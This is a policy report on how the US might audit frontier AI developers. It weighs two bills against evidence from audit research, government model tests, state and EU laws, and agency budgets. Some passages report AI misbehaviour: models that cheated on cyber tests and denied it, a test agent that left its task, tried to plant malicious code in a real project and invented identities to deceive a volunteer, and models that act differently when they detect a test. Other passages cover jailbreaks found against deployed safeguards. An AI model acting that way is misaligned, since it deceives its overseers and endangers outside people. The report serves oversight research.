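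In 1986 the savings bank regulator sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. They reported in 2017 that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside staff arrived. This makes it more likely that the lack of supervision had caused the risk-taking.

The savings bank system also divided the work in a way an AI regulator might repeat. Examiners, who belonged to a separate federal office, checked the accounts against the rules but could not demand corrections. Supervisors judged whether a bank was safe and pressed its directors to fix problems. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but the number of examinations also fell sharply, so the study can't separate the effects of the two jobs. It shows that banks reacted within about two years when both jobs were going undone. A law that gave an AI agency strong powers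 but left its posts empty could have a similar effect.

### Whether inspecting auditors improves their work

The closest evidence on how Commerce might supervise IVOs comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some governments long refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that did not.

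Auditors in countries that admitted inspectors warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries that did not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. But the countries did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, and the additional warnings were not necessarily all correct.

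DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors identified more faults in an accounting firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later gave more clients a failing opinion. It gave more of those opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors, so it was not simply becoming harsher with everyone. Its fees also rose, which suggests that it was doing more work.

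Both studies support giving Commerce the right to inspect IVOs' work. Neither tested what would happen if a public body also chose the auditor, because clients still hired and paid the inspected audit firms.

### How the two bills compare with the evidence

The table compares the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 on the features that these studies examined.

| Design feature | What the studies found | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 |
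|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment was part of the Gujarat package that cut false reports by 81% | The developer chooses its IVO | The Energy Department runs the tests |
| Payment | The Gujarat package paid auditors a set fee from a central fund | The developer pays its IVO | Testers do not depend on a fee from the developer |
| Rechecks | The Gujarat package included unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | Commerce can order another assessment, but no set share | No required recheck of the department's tests |
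| Reward for accuracy | False reports fell in a package that later added a bonus | An IVO can lose its licence for missing inadequate safeguards | None |
| Freedom to choose where to look | Targeted inspections did up to two or three times as much good as random ones | IVOs examine records, systems and staff under an approved plan | Officials can demand what the program needs, but the listed examples all concern the model |
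| The examiner's other loyalties | State bank examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high | Commerce also promotes AI exports | The Energy Department also builds and uses AI |
| Enough staff | Savings banks took more risk after supervisors left | No money authorized for supervision | 90 days to set up the program |
| Consequence of a bad result | Only the dirtiest Gujarat factories, which risked closure, cleaned up much | Emergency orders, but no automatic penalty for inadequate repairs | No passing score and no power to withhold approval |

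S. 2938 avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits, but its tests would not necessarily be strict. Government examiners who applied identical rules to the same banks still differed widely in strictness.

To match the Gujarat reforms, the FRONTIER Act would have to let Commerce assign the IVOs, pay them a set fee and repeat some of their tests. Making only one of these changes might achieve little, because the Gujarat researchers expected them to work together.

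Random assignment would be harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Commerce might start with two or three IVOs. An auditor also needs time to learn how a complicated company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such companies. Commerce could assign an IVO to a developer for two or three years and then move it, although an IVO near the end of its term might still hope to win other work from that developer.

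### Rare disasters and few companies

All these studies depended on harms that happen often enough to measure. Inspectors can measure a factory's waste on any working day, and enough injuries occur at hundreds of dangerous workplaces in a few years to reveal a 9 percent decline. An AI audit, however, is meant to prevent catastrophes that may never have happened before, at a handful of companies.

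Suppose six developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a good audit system would halve it. If the risks are independent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 55 percent without the audits and 74 percent with them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the audits worked. A randomized trial with three developers in each group would have the same problem.

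Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as agents breaking out of a test environment or users getting around safeguards. But better audits can raise those counts by getting more failures recorded. Levine described how reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Levine's team avoided this problem by using insurance claims, because inspections gave companies no new reason to change what they claimed. AI regulators have no comparable independent record of most incidents inside a developer. Fewer small failures also might not mean a lower risk of catastrophe, if the two have different causes.

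Rechecks of AI audits would also be less conclusive. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment as the auditors, so a large, consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. Two honest teams can reach different results on an AI model because one tried harder to draw out a dangerous ability, or because the developer changed the model between tests. If developers preserved the exact version the auditor examined and the auditor recorded every attempt, that would rule out some of these innocent explanations.

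Commerce could still measure whether auditors find problems it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Officials could plant a hidden fault in a test copy of a model, or remove a safeguard from it, and give the copy to several IVOs. They would learn more about the auditors' skill from twenty such tests than from many years without a disaster. But the tests would measure only how well auditors find the kinds of fault officials thought to plant.

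## What audits and government tests of AI have found so far

There is some direct evidence on AI audits, though no one has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI auditors. US and British government testers have examined frontier models, nearly always with the developer's permission. Private evaluators have started to review how developers manage risk, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

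### Flaws in American products

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had already worked with the center for more than a year, mostly on whether its models could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. This time the testers tried to attack the product itself, and they found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

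CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), had more time. Starting in May 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools that ordinary customers don't get.

Both institutes also tried to defeat successive versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The institutes found several weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company patched some of them and redesigned its safeguards to address one that a patch would not have fixed.

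These are the clearest cases of government testers improving an AI product. Officials found flaws that both companies' strong security staff had missed. But most of the detail comes from the companies, which described the flaws after dealing with them. Waiting to publish a flaw until it is fixed is normal in computer security, since publishing earlier would help attackers, but it also lets a company decide which tests the public hears about. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaborations voluntary, and companies have little reason to publicize one that went badly.

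### Chinese models and their developers' claims

CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. Its most detailed public reports cover Chinese open-weight models.

The first, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The American models solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". His announcement illustrates Commerce's conflict between testing AI and promoting it, though it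 doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is better evidence of independence from developers. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months before it. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like one released about eight months before it. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were secret, so DeepSeek could not have trained for those. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

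To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted these values to all the test results and converted ability into a score on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. A single score makes models easy to compare, but it can hide a dangerous strength in one subject, so an auditor would still need the results for each subject.

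In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that this newer Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released three weeks earlier. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and they did not reliably stop it from helping with hacking. CAISI also warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

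Both reports show how much results depend on the tester's choices. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI measured the American models' hacking ability with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. An outsider using the public versions would probably have reported lower scores.

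### British tests of hacking ability

AISI has published the fullest record of tests on unreleased or restricted American models. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

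AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. AISI also expected the model to score higher with more computing power.

The results went out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the same attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in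 February, and by May both new models had well exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that AISI found cheating on cyber tasks in all five frontier models it checked, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. An auditor who sees only the final score could credit a model with a skill it doesn't have. Reading the full record of each attempt takes much longer, but it also reveals whether the model lies about its work.

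### When a government test went wrong

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An AI agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had instead tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project. It had invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused.

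AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. The activity began on July 25 and went unnoticed for three days because AISI had no system for watching the agents while they worked. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

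AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Any US agency that tests powerful models would face the same hazard, and deeper access to the models would increase it. None of the main bills requires outside inspection of the government's own testers. AISI disclosed the incident itself and planned a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A US statute could require both disclosure and outside review.

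### The Energy Department's nuclear work

Much less is public about the Energy Department's testing. The best-documented case is its work with Anthropic, which began in 2024. Specialists from the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons arm, tested in a classified setting whether Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge.

The NNSA and Anthropic then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics like power plants or medicine. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that did not expose secrets, and Anthropic used it to train the filter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on artificial conversations, the filter had caught about 95 percent of the dangerous examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. By then, Anthropic had started using the filter on real conversations.

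This supports the department's claim to nuclear expertise, since Anthropic could not have written the list alone. But the published accuracy figures come from Anthropic, and artificial conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones. The findings about the models are classified, so outsiders can't judge how serious the original risk was or how much the filter reduced it.

### What voluntary testing says about government competence

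CAISI and AISI have shown that government teams can find serious flaws in leading products and correct a developer's inflated scores. Among the agencies in the main bills, only Commerce has a substantial public record of such testing. The NSA's tests are classified, so Congress can't judge from the public record whether the NSA would do better or worse.

The record also contains almost no evidence about unwilling companies. A developer that volunteers for a test can limit what the testers see, and it has some reason to cooperate with people who help it fix problems. A compulsory auditor might have to deal with missing logs, delays and lawyers. It is also unknown how many flaws the testers missed, because no second team has repeated a sample of their work the way CMS rechecks laboratories.

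CAISI's agreements with AI developers are mostly secret. When it signed agreements with more developers in May 2026, the administration did not disclose the terms or say what would happen after a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit CAISI's new instructions. CAISI now oversees TRAINS, a group of specialists from several agencies that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

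A broader count suggests that findings often lead to no visible change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators, published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86 percent), the company had not publicly described a specific and proportionate response that it linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 safety-related findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

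The 86 percent figure probably overstates neglect, since a company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not responding. But outsiders could not tell such a company from one that did nothing. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to answer an IVO in writing within 14 days would help, and it would place little burden on developers.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole approach, arguing that it makes the public prove a model is dangerous when the developer should have to prove it safe. It quotes AISI's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". That is a good reason not to treat a clean result as approval, but it doesn't show that tests are useless, since a regulator with the power to stop releases would also need them.

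### Private audits and the four assurance levels

Private evaluators depend even more on the developers' goodwill. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68 percent of the evaluations themselves. A small number of outside organizations did the rest, and some of them received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

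In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, set out a more demanding system with dozens of researchers from other organizations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

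- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would take much less on trust. Auditors did not yet have the technology or organization for it in January 2026.
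- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It was also out of reach.

The FRONTIER Act's assessments would need something close to AAL-2, because an IVO must judge management and internal models as well as products. No law could yet guarantee that auditors would catch a developer determined to deceive them.

The first pilots were modest. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which shows that competitors can cooperate on model tests, although neither company let the other examine its security or management.

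METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessments in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. METR's method includes asking whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. METR also worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June and with Anthropic to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

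By September, leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that auditors with access had a standard to apply. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a test of good behavior because it was trained to pass that test.

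Cotra's objection is strongest for loss of control. An auditor can already check whether a company restricts access to its model weights or reports incidents on time. Congress could require those audits now. It could allow more judgment, and require more published reasoning, on questions that researchers can't yet answer.

### What a public interface hides

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. They can send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's reasoning before it answers. White-box access lets an evaluator work with the model's weights.

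Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explained in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators with access to a model's weights can trace which internal signals push it toward a harmful answer. This is a much more efficient way to find failures than guessing at questions. Evaluators can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability is easily brought out. They can run these experiments on the developer's computers through a controlled connection, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights.

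White-box methods also help with models that recognize tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Someone who could only read the model's answers could not have made that comparison directly.

Auditors with complete access to a public model would still not see the models that developers keep for their own use. Researchers quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) said that companies often had not put safeguards on these internal models. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents in internal tests, so an audit law limited to released products would miss an important part of the danger.

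A full audit needs both the model's weights and the company's records. The FRONTIER Act's access rules for IVOs don't mention weights, while S. 2938 mentions weights but not company records.

### Public or private testers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to work out how to divide auditing between public and private bodies. It found that no single arrangement suited every industry. Public bodies tended to be the better choice where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive, and it was expensive for outsiders to check a company's claims.

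All three conditions apply to the most dangerous tests of frontier models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that use a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, for which other industries already have methods.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models. They also worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. But they want a public body to approve standards and discipline auditors, so the main disagreement is over who should run the most sensitive tests.

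The government record favors Stein's division for nuclear and other classified subjects, where private firms lack the secret information they would need. It is less decisive for cyber tests, since METR and other private groups also do skilled technical work. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues, including Stein, treat writing a test and running it as separate jobs. The government could write a secret biological test and let a licensed auditor run it. This arrangement might suit Commerce if Congress chose the FRONTIER Act.

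### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, is the clearest American example of a mandatory AI audit. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

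Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. They could not tell whether the others had broken the law or used no tool that it covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

The city's consumer protection agency had trouble telling them apart too. The state comptroller reviewed its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized inaccurate reviews and the handling of complaints (DLA Piper,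 *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

A frontier law would cover a handful of famous companies, which a regulator could find much more easily. The federal bills' threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves companies less room for interpretation than the phrase "substantially assist". But a developer could still decide that an incident was too minor to report, so the regulator would also need to check companies that report nothing.

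### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state. They don't have to hire outside evaluators, but they must disclose the extent to which any took part in assessing a new model.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design their own risk management, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues concluded after a year that California still needed better evaluators and fuller incident reports. In September, according to Mills, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to advance independent oversight and study an AI shutdown switch.

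New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with revenue above $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026). The department has experience examining companies that are reluctant to share their records, which is an advantage over an agency that has only tested the systems of companies that volunteered. It has no comparable experience with frontier models.

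The Illinois act, which requires yearly outside audits, became law in July 2026, but its first duties start in 2027, so it has no results yet.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure duties from January 1, 2027 | Enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Who oversees or enforces | Emergency services office and attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
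| Outside examination | Developers disclose any | No required private audit | Private audit every year | Commission can evaluate models |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has held the strongest of these powers since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its interface or source code. It can also investigate risks that might affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses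 access, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

The Commission's powers come closer to an examination power than anything a US agency has over frontier models. A developer can't end an evaluation by withdrawing its consent, the way it can with CAISI. But the powers were only four months old in early December, too new to show whether the Commission can use them well.

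Their reach inside a developer may also be uncertain. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an agent that escaped from an internal test. The Commission could answer that the act also requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with dangers arising from development. Congress could avoid the same dispute by keeping the FRONTIER Act's language, which expressly extends IVO assessments to models used internally.

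## Staff, money and technical means: what each agency has and what auditing would take

A US agency with powers like the European Commission's would still need staff able to use them. CAISI, the Commerce Department center behind most of the government's published tests of frontier models, gets $10 million a year from Congress. That is about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Energy Department has far more money and staff, but its published totals mostly cover nuclear and scientific work.

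### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a maximum, since Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's work on AI that year and let "up to" $10 million of it go to CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ reported.

The center also had a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. The think tank IFP therefore estimated that CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Once the loan runs out, CAISI will have less to spend unless Congress raises its appropriation.

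Proposals for the center's future budget range from $20 million to $100 million a year:

| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending law for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| House bill to write CAISI into law (H.R. 9363) | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| IFP's "limited" version of CAISI | $26 million | Think tank estimate |
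| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress |
| IFP's "equipped" version of CAISI | $84 million | Think tank estimate |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft |

The House bill and the discussion draft would only authorize these sums. The center couldn't spend any of the money until a separate appropriations law provided it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes duties for the $100 million that go well beyond supervising auditors, including voluntary standards and monitoring AI progress.

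Representative Jay Obernolte called the $20 million for CAISI in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both supported a higher figure. Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act gives the job of supervising auditors to a new Under Secretary, so money for CAISI would not necessarily pay for that work.

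IFP built its estimates from a list of tasks that the Trump administration had already given CAISI. In the $84 million version, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million, running tests and following the progress of AI costs $13.7 million, and sharing findings and working with industry and other countries costs $10.2 million. Another $3.5 million would bring AI specialists into government. The rest is for support staff, computing and contracts. None of these tasks includes examining a developer's security or management, so full audits would cost more. IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI and consulted evaluation organizations that might win some of the contracts, but its total is close to what Britain already spends.

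The president's request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. (NIST's budget office gave the total as $28 million in June.) Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. IFP noted that officials had prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how quickly models' hacking skills were improving.

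The same request would cut NIST as a whole by $993 million, more than half its budget. About two-thirds of that cut is money Congress had added for particular projects, but NIST's research programs would also shrink. The biotechnology program would lose 35 percent, although biological weapons are among the risks CAISI tests for.

The House has proposed $1.3 billion for NIST and the Senate $1.1 billion, both well above the president's request. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the House figure for NIST's laboratory programs is slightly below his request. If that figure became law, NIST would have to take money from other research to expand CAISI.

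Congress had not settled any of this by early December. The temporary law funding the government expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Commerce spends much more on restricting technology than on testing AI. The Senate bill would give its Bureau of Industry and Security $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Commerce used the bureau's powers when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The bureau has about 40 times the budget of the center that could have tested those models, though the two budgets aren't directly comparable because the bureau polices exports of many kinds.

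### CAISI's staff and leadership

NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, up from 81 the year before, while its main research account lost 225 posts. The 93 include posts at its Information Technology Laboratory as well as at CAISI. CAISI's $11 million base is about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, so it would pay for roughly 18 of the 93 posts if the money were spread evenly. The president's request would add 34 posts.

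The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026).

The White House has also taken a larger part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to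 a White House office.

Supporters of the move say that being closer to the president could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. That fear has some basis, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI did publish its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, but in August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing reports.

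The lack of published reports also undermines the case for a bigger budget. NIST told Congress to judge the extra $16 million by the number of reports CAISI publishes on frontier models, and promised eight in 2027 with the money and four without it. If CAISI publishes nothing, Congress can't use that measure to tell whether the money improved CAISI's testing.

CAISI's other duties could take staff away from audits. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center in March. Two were to support the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. The others were to track competition with China, help companies deploy American AI securely, and protect it from adversaries. A law that gave CAISI the power to audit could also reserve staff for audits, so that the director couldn't reassign them.

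### What the other candidates have

The Energy Department's laboratories have more than 40,000 technical staff. For fiscal year 2027, the president requested $32.8 billion for the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons arm. The request was a 12 percent increase, according to GovExec (2026), and more than 3,000 times CAISI's appropriation. The department is large enough to absorb an AI testing program easily, but these totals don't show whether it already has the testers.

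The Department of Health and Human Services would also start with staff who mainly do other work. The FDA is already short of trained inspectors, so moving some of them to AI audits would further reduce drug inspections. Having a small group of biologists write tests for another agency would take far fewer staff from the FDA and the CDC.

The NSA's capacity for testing AI is classified, but Congress's intelligence committees can ask for the figures privately and should do so before giving the NSA power to conduct compulsory reviews. The cybersecurity agency CISA would write the shutdown rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. IFP reported that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic released the model to selected users.

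A new agency built around CAISI, as ControlAI proposes, would start with perhaps a few dozen people and CAISI's unfilled director's post.

### Pay and hiring

Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST plans to offer most of CAISI's new technical staff $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP, a think tank, used $195,200 as a typical technical salary, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and said team leaders would need more. Most of the technical posts NIST has requested would therefore pay about $26,000 to $51,000 less than IFP's typical salary.

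Existing law allows higher pay. IFP suggested two routes: a special pay system for senior scientists and appointments outside the usual civil service rules. The House bill on CAISI would also let the agency hire "critical technical experts", but caps their number. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it too, because the right number was unclear.

Kratsios wants people to come to the center for "tours of duty". Short terms would bring in staff who know how the newest models work, and some engineers might accept lower pay for two years but not for twenty. But a tester who expects to return to a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Bank examiners did not seem to become lenient in the hope of getting a bank job, but they have thousands of possible employers, while a frontier AI specialist has only a handful. A law could bar former testers from working for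 a company they had recently audited, although this would make recruitment harder.

The skills are also unevenly spread. Of the 34 posts in the president's request, only two are for specialists in offensive hacking and two for physical scientists. The plan lists no biologist by title. IFP expected other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, to help write tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. An agency could borrow such experts for a few months, but it would depend on other departments' willingness to lend them.

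Outside money could help with some of these problems but create conflicts of interest. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a NIST foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects. Such funding may be harmless for a research center. But if CAISI became an auditor, a developer could be paying the salary of someone who tests its models, and the Gujarat experiment shows why Congress should avoid that.

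### Secure computers, model weights and the pace of releases

Testers need computing power to run models, and more of it can raise a model's score. IFP set aside 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $6 million a year in the $84 million version. That may be enough to run standard tests. Retraining copies of a model to bring out hidden abilities would cost more. A law could require developers to supply the computing power, but officials would then have to check that the developer had given them the same model it sells.

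Secret tests also need secure computers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for rapidly expanding secure AI computing for sensitive government use and protecting CAISI's mission from political turnover. Commerce could pay to use the Energy Department's secure computers, but its testers would need security clearances for classified work, and a new employee might wait months to get a clearance.

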